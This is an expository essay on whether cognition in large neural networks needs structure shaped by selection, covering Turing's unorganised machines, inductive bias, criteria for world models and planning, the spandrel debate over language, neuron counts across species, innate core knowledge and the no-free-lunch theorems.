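# Does cognition in large neural networks require structure shaped by selection?

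## The question and its terms

In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a report, "Intelligent Machinery", for the National Physical Laboratory in London. It describes computing machines made of simple, neuron-like units wired largely at random, which Turing called unorganised machines. He proposed that the cortex of a human infant is such a machine, and that suitable training could organise it.

People still disagree about whether cognition requires structure shaped by selection, and the debate is now mostly about artificial neural networks. Some researchers hold that a network can model the world, plan or communicate only if a selection process has built suitable structure into it, as evolution has with brains. Others think that a large, general network can acquire these abilities by learning, or that they come with size alone.

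In Turing's simplest design, the A-type machine, each unit is in state 0 or 1 and takes input from two units picked at random. At every tick of a central clock, the unit moves to state 1 − xy, where x and y are its inputs' states one tick earlier, so it goes to 0 only when both were 1. Logicians call this operation NAND, for "not and", and enough NAND units in the right arrangement can compute any function from 0s and 1s to 0s and 1s.

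In the B-type machine every connection also has a switch. One setting inverts the signal, and the other replaces it with a constant 1. A NAND unit that receives a constant 1 on one input responds only to its other input, so the second setting in effect cuts the wire. An outside teacher organises the machine by choosing which wires to cut. Turing called this "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

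Turing claimed that a B-type machine with enough units could do any required job. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, found that the machine as he defined it cannot compute some simple functions, apparently including exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Putting two switches in a row on each connection fixes this. A harder problem is that Turing had no procedure for setting the switches. A teacher who already knows the right circuit can set them, but then the organisation comes from the teacher.

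Turing did try rewards and punishments on another design, the P-type, which is not a network but a machine with a mostly blank table of instructions. It fills in blanks at random as it runs; a "pleasure" signal makes the tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erases them. He trained one, with an external memory added, to act as a universal computer, but called the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it required so much intelligence from the trainer. Training eventually worked, according to Copeland and Proudfoot, because connections could change in strength by small amounts, while Turing's switches could only flip.

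### Networks and training

In a modern neural network, each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and sends the result on. The network's architecture is how many units it has, which units feed which others, and what operations they perform. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers.

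Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the network makes far fewer errors. Nobody has to know in advance which weights matter, whereas Turing's teacher had to supply that knowledge.

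The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can use information from all earlier tokens when it processes each new one. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Engineers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the network for shorter periods on particular tasks, such as following instructions.

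### Structure and bias

In a network, structure is any non-random organisation that affects what the network computes. It can be in the wiring, the weights or the learning rule. Inherited structure is the part present before the learner's own experience begins, whether it came from evolution, engineers or earlier training.

What a network inherits depends on which point we count as the start of learning. At the beginning of pretraining, a transformer inherits an architecture and a learning rule. When it later learns a new task from a few examples, it inherits everything that pretraining left in its weights. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the network started out blank simply because they chose different starting points.

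Strictly speaking, no useful learner starts out blank. Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, so a learner needs some other basis for preferring one rule to another. This basis is usually called inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without it cannot predict new cases, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes soft biases, which favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well but rule none out. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the bias in deep networks is implicit in the learning algorithm, though nobody designed the algorithm to have it, and researchers typically identify it as a preference for smooth functions or for solutions with small weights.

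Learning needs some inherited structure, so the dispute is over how specific that structure must be. On grammar, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that standard transformers have no innate knowledge of language but do have general biases that explain much of their success with it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likens these biases to a loose collection of soft constraints from many sources, rather than a ready-made grammar with a few parameters left to set.

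Nativists and empiricists have long argued about the same question in humans and animals, and *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) extends their dispute to artificial systems. An old difficulty applies there too, since philosophers still debate whether any satisfactory general account of innateness exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* notes.

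### Two senses of selection

In its narrow sense, selection is the whole cycle seen in biological evolution, in which variants arise and the ones that do better leave more copies. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring. Some biologists and philosophers use "selection" only for the second of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls that usage "focused" and the one that covers the whole cycle "capacious".

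In the broad sense, selection is any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well. Price (1995) argued that science needed a general concept of selection, and that the lack of a clear one had held back any general theory. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) had already compared learning to evolution.

Gradient descent is selection only in the wide sense. It normally adjusts a single network, with no population or offspring, and computes each change from the error instead of trying changes at random. Drawing random networks until one fits the data is also selection in the wide sense, because it discards the networks that fail. A single random network that nobody has trained or filtered is not a product of selection in either sense. Because the wide sense covers so much, the claim that cognition needs selection in that sense is much weaker than it may sound.

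### Three claims that people run together

With these terms in hand, "cognition needs structure shaped by selection" comes apart into three claims:

1. Structure specific to the ability must be in the network before learning starts.
2. Some selective process, in the wide sense, must act on the network.
3. That process must be biological evolution or something close to it.

Someone can deny the first claim by pointing to a transformer that writes grammatical English after pretraining, since its weights began as random numbers and nothing in its architecture was specific to English or grammar. The same person can accept the second claim, because throughout pretraining, gradient descent strengthened whatever lowered the loss. They will probably reject the third, because nothing in the process reproduced.

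The third claim implies the second, because the wide sense includes evolution. Otherwise the claims are fairly independent. An engineer could write a planner into a network by hand, and the structure would then precede learning without any selection (unless the engineer's own trial and error counts). Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. For example, the fact that a transformer needed training supports the second claim but not the third.

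Each claim also comes in different strengths. Saying that something is "necessary" means that no network could have the ability without it, so one clear counterexample refutes the claim. Saying that it is "helpful" means that a network with it learns faster, from less data or more reliably, which we can test only by comparing networks with and without it. A claim about how the ability arose in animals is historical, and the evidence for it comes from brains, genomes and infants.

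The study of grammar shows why this matters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the strong claim that grammar is unlearnable in principle without innate knowledge from the weaker claim that the speech children hear is too limited for them to learn it from. A language model that acquires grammar from text is an "existence proof" against the strong claim. It does not refute the weaker one, because a language model's training is very unlike a childhood. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) similarly concludes only that if a network handles syntax as people do, then acquiring that skill does not require an innate principle restricting the learner to Merge, the operation that many linguists think builds sentences by joining two expressions into one. This does not settle whether human children have such a principle.

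Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A network that does not learn to plan may lack inherited structure, but it may also be too small or have been trained on the wrong data. Evolution gave animals a great deal of inherited structure, but that does not rule out other routes to cognition.

### What would count as evidence

The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a **world model** as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. Good predictions in unfamiliar situations are evidence of a world model, but good predictions alone don't establish that a system has one. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, and that crediting the table with a model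 of the game would be unhelpful.

Their own criteria concern the network's internal activity, from which a simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to recover the state of the world. To count as *learned*, the state must be harder to recover from the raw input, since otherwise the network has done nothing to extract it. To count as *emergent*, it must be harder to recover from the output, since otherwise the task itself forced the network to represent it. To count as *causal*, it must affect what the network does. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at 1, it wrote positive text.

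These criteria omit the effects of actions by design, so a network could meet all of them and still have no world model as the survey defines one.

**Planning** is representing future steps or outcomes and letting them determine the present action. The behavioural sign is an early choice that makes sense only in view of a later one. Finding information about future output inside the network is not enough to show planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates this with a model that simply counts 0, 2, 4, 6. An observer could probably predict many of the model's later outputs from its internal activity, even though counting takes no planning.

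They set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later, and it must also cause the model to produce a context that the word fits. Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It has planned, in this sense, if a representation of "accountant" made it write "an" and not "a". A model might also represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and that representation might cause the last word. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the second condition fails. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise asks for both encoding evidence of what information is present and causal evidence of what information the model uses.

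**Communication.** If two networks do better at a shared task when they can exchange messages, they may be communicating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages carry information about the sender's situation or actions, from positive listening, where messages affect what the receiver does. A sender's messages can be highly informative even if the receiver ignores them all. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) therefore recommends changing the message and checking whether the receiver's next action changes.

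The entry on signalling in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes a standard biological definition from Maynard Smith and Harper, on which a signal must have evolved because of its effect on others. This makes the third claim true of signals by definition. The requirement excludes accidents and mere cues, such as a deer's limp, which helps a wolf choose its prey but does not benefit the deer. But the entry also counts individual learning and social transmission as selective mechanisms, and it allows that the definition could be widened to cover learned signals. Only the wider definition leaves anything to investigate in artificial networks.

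### Four views

Researchers have defended four main answers to the question:

- Complex abilities can come as by-products of a large brain or network, without any process having selected for them.
- Learning depends on structure that evolution, or an engineer, has put in place beforehand.
- A general network with enough data and computing power can learn these abilities without any structure specific to them.
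- Training is itself a kind of selection, so a trained network that models, plans or communicates is one more case of cognition that selection has shaped.

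## Can a complex ability be a by-product of a large brain?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould are the best-known defenders of the idea that complex abilities can arise as by-products of brain size. Both applied the idea to human language, and their critics replied that only natural selection could explain such an intricate ability.

*Chomsky Contra Darwin* (Dennett, 1995) quotes Chomsky's 1988 suggestion that parts of language may reflect "physical laws applying to a brain of a certain degree of complexity". *Natural language and natural selection* (Pinker and Bloom, 1990), the main reply to this view, quotes a fuller version from 1982. In it, Chomsky suggests that selection might have favoured bigger brains or more cortical surface for reasons unrelated to language, and that the resulting brain could have had special properties that selection never acted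 on individually. He added that nobody knew how physical laws apply to billions of neurons packed into a space the size of a basketball. He was raising a possibility and did not argue for any particular evolutionary history.

Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, accepts that natural selection made the human brain big, for a few reasons related to life on the African savannas. But he argues that a brain with that much computing power could do thousands of things unrelated to those reasons. His usual examples were reading, writing and arithmetic. He added language because its universal features seemed to him too quirky, and too unlike anything else in nature, to be improvements on ancestral grunts and gestures. By 1991 his list also included art, commerce and war, according to *Adaptations Exaptations Spandrels* (1998), a critique of his position.

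Gould called such by-products spandrels, after the tapering triangular spaces left where rounded arches meet at right angles beneath a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the building existed to frame them. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, used this example to warn biologists against inferring a structure's origin from its current use. For example, *Tyrannosaurus* presumably used its tiny front legs for something, but they may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba later coined the word "exaptation" for a structure that is useful in a role for which selection did not build it.

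Chomsky and Gould both doubted that language was a product of selection for language, but they had incompatible views of the mind. Gould thought of the brain as a general-purpose computer. Chomsky thought that children start with most of the structure of grammar and only have to learn a few settings. So Chomsky accepted that structure specific to language exists before learning, and doubted only that selection for language had produced it.

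### The argument from adaptive complexity

Pinker and Bloom's case against both men has three premises:

1. Arrangements of matter that can perform a demanding function, such as seeing, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements.
2. Natural selection is the only physical process in which being good at the function helps to cause the structure.
3. The human capacity for grammar has many parts whose details suit a demanding function, which is to send propositions through a serial channel.

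They conclude that natural selection shaped the capacity for grammar.

Their model case is the eye. It has a transparent lens, an opening that adjusts to the light, a light-sensitive layer exactly where the image comes into focus, and muscles that keep it aligned with the other eye. The first premise rules out luck as an explanation. The second rules out the alternatives that Gould and Lewontin listed, such as random drift in gene frequencies or general laws of growth, because none of these makes a lineage more likely to end up with an arrangement that can see. Under selection, each small change that improves vision tends to spread, even when the advantage is slight. J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a variant that gives its bearers 1% more offspring goes from 0.1% of the population to 99.9% in just over 4,000 generations.

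The third premise introduces grammar. A thought about who did what to whom has a branching structure, but speech is one sound after another. A speaker therefore has to turn the structure into a sequence, and a listener has to rebuild it quickly and with limited memory. Word order distinguishes "man bites dog" from "dog bites man". Grouping words into phrases lets the listener know that the trees are large in "large trees grow dark berries". In languages with freer word order, endings on nouns show who did what, and endings on verbs show when an event happens.

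Pinker and Bloom tried to show that this account of grammar's function would not fit just any facts. Grammar is poorly suited to private reasoning, since it is full of ambiguity and includes pronunciation rules that only a listener could need. It also conveys exact shapes and subtle emotions poorly, although people would benefit from conveying both well.

One objection is that much of grammar looks arbitrary. English speakers can ask "Who did John see Mary with?" but not "Who did John see Mary and?", and the restriction has no obvious benefit. Pinker and Bloom compare such rules to the settings that a computer and a printer use to exchange data, which can be arbitrary as long as both machines use the same ones. Selection could therefore favour an arbitrary rule because other speakers already followed it. This answers the objection, but it makes the third premise harder to test, because useful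 and apparently useless features of grammar now both count as consistent with design.

Pinker and Bloom concede that a by-product can be useful without further selection. One wading bird uses its wings to block reflections on the water while it looks for fish. Almost any flat object will block light, so a wing that evolved for the hard task of flying is also good enough for this easy one. But they hold that selection must have modified a structure that went from an easy task to a hard one, as when insects' solar heat panels became working wings.

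The concession matters more than they allow, because whether an ability can be an unmodified by-product depends on how much new structure it needs beyond what the organism already has. Counting the parts of the finished ability does not measure that. A brain that already represented events, participants and times might have needed a lot of new structure to acquire grammar, or only a little.

Pinker and Bloom also argued that a large brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for language, citing Eric Lenneberg's studies of nanencephaly, a condition in which the brain stays extremely small. They cited Myrna Gopnik's reports of people who had trouble with number, tense and case but were otherwise intellectually normal, including a ten-year-old who came top of his mathematics class. Gopnik's cases show that a brain of roughly normal size does not guarantee every part of grammar. They do not show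 that selection built the missing parts, because a by-product can also fail to develop. Pinker and Bloom expected that adding more neurons would produce a very big generator of random patterns.

### Who does the co-opting?

Dennett accepted everything that Gould had said about the growth of the brain but denied that it mattered. Even if the enlarged brain was a spandrel and language an exaptation, he argued, exaptations are still adaptations, so the capacity for language would be as much an adaptation as a bird's wing. But Gould's definition of an exaptation includes structures that an organism uses without any modification, like the wading bird's visor. Dennett therefore has to assume that selection later modified the enlarged brain for language, which is the point at issue.

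Pinker put the challenge better in a 1997 exchange with Gould in The New York Review of Books. Gould had written that organisms may later "co-opt" spandrels, and Pinker asked who or what does the co-opting. Most snails, for example, have a hollow around the axis of the shell, and a few species brood their eggs in it. These species are no cleverer than other snails, so selection must have altered their bodies and nervous systems to exploit the space. People can co-opt a by-product within a lifetime, as when they rest glasses on their noses, but only because they are intelligent, so it would be circular to explain human intelligence by our ability to co-opt by-products.

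Pinker also thought that Gould had reversed the cause and the by-product. A big brain uses a lot of energy, is vulnerable to blows and makes childbirth dangerous, so selection is unlikely to have favoured size for its own sake. It more probably favoured better computation, which happened to need more tissue.

Gould answered that selection may well modify a spandrel later, as he had always said, but that this does not change how the spandrel arose. He also accused Pinker of confusing complex design with complex *adaptive* design. He agreed that selection is the only known cause of structures that work extremely well, but insisted that complexity in general has other causes. His example was our knowledge that we will die. Consciousness presumably evolved for other reasons and brought this knowledge with it, and the knowledge may then have inspired religion.

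Knowledge of death is a persuasive example of a by-product, but it is a conclusion that a reasoning animal can draw, whereas grammar seems to be a mechanism with many coordinated parts. Gould accepted that selection is the only known source of design that works well. His case for language as a by-product therefore requires either that grammar is less like an eye than Pinker and Bloom thought, or that the rest of the brain already had most of what grammar needs.

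### Reading, arithmetic and learning

Reading is a good test because both sides agree that evolution did not select for it. Pinker pointed out in the same exchange that archaeology shows that writing is a recent invention, and that cultures that had no contact with its inventors lack it. He added that most evolutionary psychologists regard art, music, religion and science as by-products too. Reading is also demanding, since very few arrangements of matter can turn marks on paper into words. If only natural selection could produce such arrangements, it would be hard to explain how anyone learned to read.

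People can read partly because reading relies mostly on machinery that selection had already shaped. Vision, memory and spoken language all existed before writing. *Allocating structure to function* collects evidence that even very simple animals' brains use the same elements for many functions. In the worm *C. elegans*, a single smell neuron can direct the animal towards an odour or away from it, depending on which chemical signals are present. The review also argues that because the brain can rewire itself, existing circuits can take up new kinds of information without selection having to create a dedicated circuit for every stage of processing. This makes it plausible that reading is a new function of old machinery, though it does not show which circuits a child uses to read.

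Brain areas that evolved before writing still have to connect particular letters with particular sounds or words. These connections differ between scripts, so neither genes nor brain size could supply them. Children form them through practice: when a child misreads a word, someone corrects her or she notices that the sentence makes no sense, and the connections change as a result. The brain structure used for reading therefore develops within one lifetime, partly because it makes the child good at reading.

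The second premise is therefore false as a claim about every physical process, because brains can change their own structure in response to success and failure. It does hold for eyes, since trying to see does not grow a lens.

Pinker and Bloom themselves describe such a process, which Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated in 1987. Each simulated organism had 20 connections and gained nothing unless all 20 were set correctly. If genes alone fixed the settings, only about one organism in a million (one in 2²⁰) would have the right combination by chance, and sexual reproduction would immediately break it up. Hinton and Nowlan instead left about half the connections open to learning. An organism tried random settings for these until it found the combination that worked, and then kept it.

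About one in a thousand of the organisms with ten innate connections had all ten right. Such an organism had ten connections left to set, with 1,024 possible combinations, so a thousand random tries gave it roughly a 62% chance of success. Organisms with more correct innate settings learned sooner and left more offspring, and evolution gradually made most of the settings innate. Pinker and Bloom used the result to show that learning can guide evolution towards a target it would otherwise almost never hit. But during its life, each organism also kept a combination because it was useful, and that step didn't involve reproduction.

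Pinker and Bloom had a serious argument for treating language differently. Children do not seem to learn grammar by finding out what communicates best. "Breaked" is perfectly clear, and "hitted" even marks a distinction between past and present that "hit" leaves out, yet children give up both forms. One- and two-year-olds will say "big dog" but not "big Fred", although the restriction only limits what they can express. If communicative success does not shape a child's grammar, they argued, it must have shaped grammar earlier, in the evolution of the species.

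But a learner can also improve by the criterion of matching what other people say, which can shape the learner's grammar even if the learner never tests whether that grammar is useful. The useful design could then come from the language the child copies. Pinker and Bloom cite Dan Slobin's finding that languages tend to grow shorter and more slurred over the generations until listeners have trouble, and speakers then introduce new endings or distinctions. So the needs of communication can shape a language through history as well as through genes. The poverty of the stimulus argument addresses the remaining question of whether a child hears enough speech to recover the grammar without innate help.

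Gould's view of the brain requires a single method of learning that suits very different tasks. He compared the brain to a computer that a company buys to process monthly cheques, but that can also do statistics or imitate a therapist. Pinker and Bloom objected that someone has to reprogram a computer for each new job. They wrote that no artificial system could learn all these skills from examples with one program, and thought it unlikely that any brain could. Large language models have made their claim about artificial systems out of date. Pinker and Bloom also accepted that neural networks might acquire complex abilities from rich, structured input instead of built-in design. They meant this as a point against Chomsky, since a network that needs such input is not getting its abilities from size.

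This weakens the case for natural selection specifically, but gives little support to the view that size is enough. In reading, the simulation and language models, learning plays the role that Chomsky and Gould gave to growth. Dennett's broader position holds up better than his reply about exaptations. He held that natural selection did some of the design of the mind, and that processes of generating and testing ideas inside the brain did the rest. The second premise becomes much more plausible if "natural selection" is replaced with "selection in the wide sense", but it then supports only the claim that some selective process must act. Pinker's charge of circularity still applies to the capacity to learn to read, because that capacity also needs an explanation.

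### Brain size and cognition across species

If abilities come with brain size, species with larger brains should be more capable. This roughly holds among non-human primates, since absolute brain size predicts a species' cognitive ability better than brain size relative to the body does. It fails across more distant groups. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the capuchin monkey, which has a 52-gram brain, with the capybara, a giant rodent that has a 75-gram brain but far less rich behaviour.

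Her explanation is that brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. She and her colleagues counted cells by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform mixture. They found that brain mass grows roughly as N^1.55 in rodents and roughly as N^1.06 in primates, where N is the number of neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times heavier, but a primate brain is only about 11 times heavier. The capuchin has 3.7 billion neurons, while the capybara has 1.6 billion.

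These rules also predict how many neurons a human-sized brain, about 1.5 kilograms, should have. The human figures below come from direct counts, and all figures are in billions.

| | Predicted for a rodent | Predicted for a primate | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain thus has slightly fewer neurons than predicted for a primate brain of its size, and the cortex, which people often credit with human intelligence, has well below the predicted number. Humans do not have an unusual share of neurons at the front of the cortex either. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that humans and seven other primate species all had about 8% of their neurons there.

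The number of neurons in the human brain is still disputed. Goriely (2024) asked in *Eighty-six billion and counting* whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025) defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* against criticism of its sample size and method. The comparison still holds if the figure is off by a fair amount, because the rodent and primate predictions differ almost eightfold.

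These counts are the best biological evidence for the by-product view. Herculano-Houzel estimates that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. She suggests that tripling the number of neurons may matter more in a brain that is already large, because the possible interactions between neurons multiply too, and that abilities might even appear at a threshold. That would look much like what Chomsky described, but nobody has yet found such a threshold. Neuron number is also only loosely correlated with cognition, and the correlation weakens as comparisons include more distantly related groups.

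Cell counts also don't measure how neurons are connected. Herculano-Houzel accepts that differences in the relative size of cortical areas, or in the connections between them, may contribute to human cognition. Evolution had already organised the primate brain before it was scaled up, so the larger brain's abilities cannot show what size does by itself. Testing that would require a large network without such organisation, such as one with random weights.

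*Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to each side. It compared brain parts across 182 mammal species, measuring each against a core made up of the medulla, midbrain and two other regions. The volume of the neocortex, the largest part of the mammalian cortex, rises as the core's volume to the power 1.40, and that of the olfactory system, which handles smell, to the power 0.66. When the core is twice as large, the neocortex is typically about 2.6 times as large and the olfactory system about 1.6 times. So a lineage could acquire a disproportionately large neocortex just because selection favoured a bigger brain overall, which is the kind of by-product that Gould had in mind.

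Yet species also depart from these trends in a regular way. Those with more neocortex than expected tend to have less olfactory tissue, and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.63. The nine-banded armadillo, which forages by smell, has a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than expected from its core. Its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, is twice as large as expected.

Imam and colleagues attribute this trade-off to differences in wiring. They took artificial networks trained on images, sound or touch and laid out their internal representations on a flat sheet. Neighbouring units drew on neighbouring parts of the input, as they do in the neocortex. Networks trained on smells or on memory for relations produced scattered maps. When the researchers let both kinds of network compete for space in a simulated brain and selected for different tasks, they reproduced the trade-off seen in mammals.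 The simulation shows only that selection for tasks could have produced the pattern. If Imam and colleagues are right, though, extra neocortex comes with wiring already suited to vision, touch and hearing, and any ability that arises as a by-product of its growth still depends on that wiring.

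## The case that learning needs inherited structure

If the by-products of a growing brain depend on its existing wiring, learning may depend on it too. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that it does, and that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. The genome contains rules for wiring the brain, and evolution has favoured rules whose circuits produce useful behaviour early and let the animal learn the rest quickly.

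### Animals with little time to learn

Zador began with how much data artificial networks needed at the time. One system for answering questions about images had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night, to collect that many in her first year. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, had suggested that people learn mostly from unlabelled data, which the senses supply in huge amounts.

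Zador doubted that even a very good algorithm of this kind would be enough. Humans mature unusually slowly, but many animals function well within about 12 days of birth. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He argued that evolution should favor such innate abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, more of the first species will survive the month and breed. Learning is useful when the environment changes faster than a species can evolve. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

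His clearest example is the deer mouse. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they cannot have copied the design from their foster mothers. They may need practice to dig well, but practice alone would not explain why the two species build differently.

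Zador treated inheritance and learning as compatible. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Together these cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so rats seem to inherit the tendency to form maps, while the content of each map depends on where they are. Zador thinks inherited circuits may help animals learn faces and language in a similar way.

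These cases show that animals rely on inherited structure. But animals have to survive their first week, so the cases are weak evidence about what a learner could learn with unlimited time and no threat to its survival.

### Core knowledge in infants

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) that infants have six systems of "core knowledge", each for a single domain. *Six systems of core knowledge, after Spelke* lists the domains as objects, agents, persons, places, forms and number. The systems work automatically and unconsciously, guide children's learning and remain active throughout life.

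Classical empiricists thought that people could learn everything with their senses and a capacity for association. Spelke thinks that learning also needs abstract concepts to guide it, and that the core systems supply them. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) counts a system as innate if it is present and working the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system deals with. Her theory is therefore a version of the claim that structure specific to an ability must precede learning.

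Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. As *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains, an experimenter shows an infant one scene until the infant loses interest, then a second scene that differs in some specific way. If the infant looks longer again, she has probably noticed the difference. The second scene may break a physical principle, such as by showing two objects in the same space. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports evidence that infants represent objects as solid and permanent, and expect agents to pursue goals efficiently.

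Adolph and Schmuckler complained that Spelke had drawn rich interpretations from thin evidence, infants' looking times. Spelke answered that experiments in which infants reach for objects support the same conclusions about their knowledge of objects. She also denied that this knowledge is rich, arguing that infants' object system is so abstract that it does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe.

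Spelke's account extends to planning. When a rat finds a familiar route blocked, it pauses, and its place cells fire in sequences that match different open paths to its goal before it chooses one. Spelke cites evidence of such sequences in animals that have never taken any action, and infers that the ability to represent possible actions may be innate. But the sequences in these animals have not yet guided a choice, so they are evidence only that some of the machinery for planning comes before experience. Spelke agrees that planning needs more than the core system for places, including ways to search through the options and to tell simulation from reality.

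Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in a child. They also want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially important until experiments rule it out. Spelke calls this an impossible standard, since no experiment can remove every source of stimulation from a living animal. She is right about the standard, but the first criticism still applies, because showing that a system works at its first use does not explain how it came to work. Spelke suspects that experience shapes the brain before birth, mostly through activity that the core systems generate internally.

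### Innate machinery in AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued that artificial systems need innate machinery too. In 2018 he argued that DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had not started as blank slates, because engineers had given them the rules of the game and a procedure for searching through possible moves. He proposed that AI researchers build in more such machinery, including ways to represent objects, places, paths and causes, and to perform operations on variables.

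He was right about the programs, but this did not show that all of their machinery was necessary. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned an internal simulation that could replace the real game (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*). It could therefore look ahead without the rules, although it still used a search procedure that engineers had written.

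Zador, too, supported his case in 2019 with a list of things AI could not do. He wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that nobody could make a machine that would build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. He doubted that scaling up existing methods would bring AI to the level of a mouse or a spider.

Much of this is now out of date, though Zador's remarks about physical skill have held up better than his remarks about language and reasoning. Large language models write fluently and solve mathematical problems that few adults can, with no built-in machinery for either. Robots have also improved. Dupoux and colleagues describe robots guided directly by models trained on images and text, and work on simulated movement that helped humanoid robots handle difficult real terrain. They add that robots still learn new skills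 partly from movements people demonstrate by remote control, which limits how quickly engineers can add skills.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Zador also cited a mathematical result against completely general learning. David Wolpert proved the first no-free-lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s. Suppose that there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and that a target function assigns one output to each input. A learner sees the correct outputs for m of the inputs and has to guess the others. Its error is the share of these guesses that are wrong. The theorem is then:

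*Averaged over all possible target functions, with equal weight on each, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen: 1 − 1/k.*

With two possible outputs, the expected error is 1/2, which is what a coin toss would achieve.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the key step by counting. With n possible inputs and k possible outputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit the data after the learner has seen the outputs for m inputs. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output, so any guess is right for one in k of them.

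Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example. Every morning you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible strategies for guessing. Every strategy gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Expecting tomorrow to resemble today is therefore no better, averaged over the eight histories, than expecting the opposite.

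The No Free Lunch theorem assigns equal weight to histories with and without a pattern. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he never meant this as a description of the world. He uses it to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the problems it meets. The uneven distribution of real problems doesn't by itself show that a given algorithm will do well, because the unevenness might suit a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the equal weighting as, in effect, an assumption that learning is impossible. They accept the familiar lesson that a learner needs an inductive bias as well as data.

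Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which a learner knows that a function on the numbers 0 to 18 has f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three observations equally well and gives f(0) = 9. A learner without a bias has no reason to prefer f(x) = x.

Evolution alone does not explain the bias, because it faces the same limit. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with genes that fix one function on the same 19 numbers. Each day the creatures all receive one input, and those that give the wrong output die. After three days, all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will be right about a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.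 Selection helps with new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the initial population. They suggest that this was probably true in real life, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which compute simple functions more often than complicated ones.

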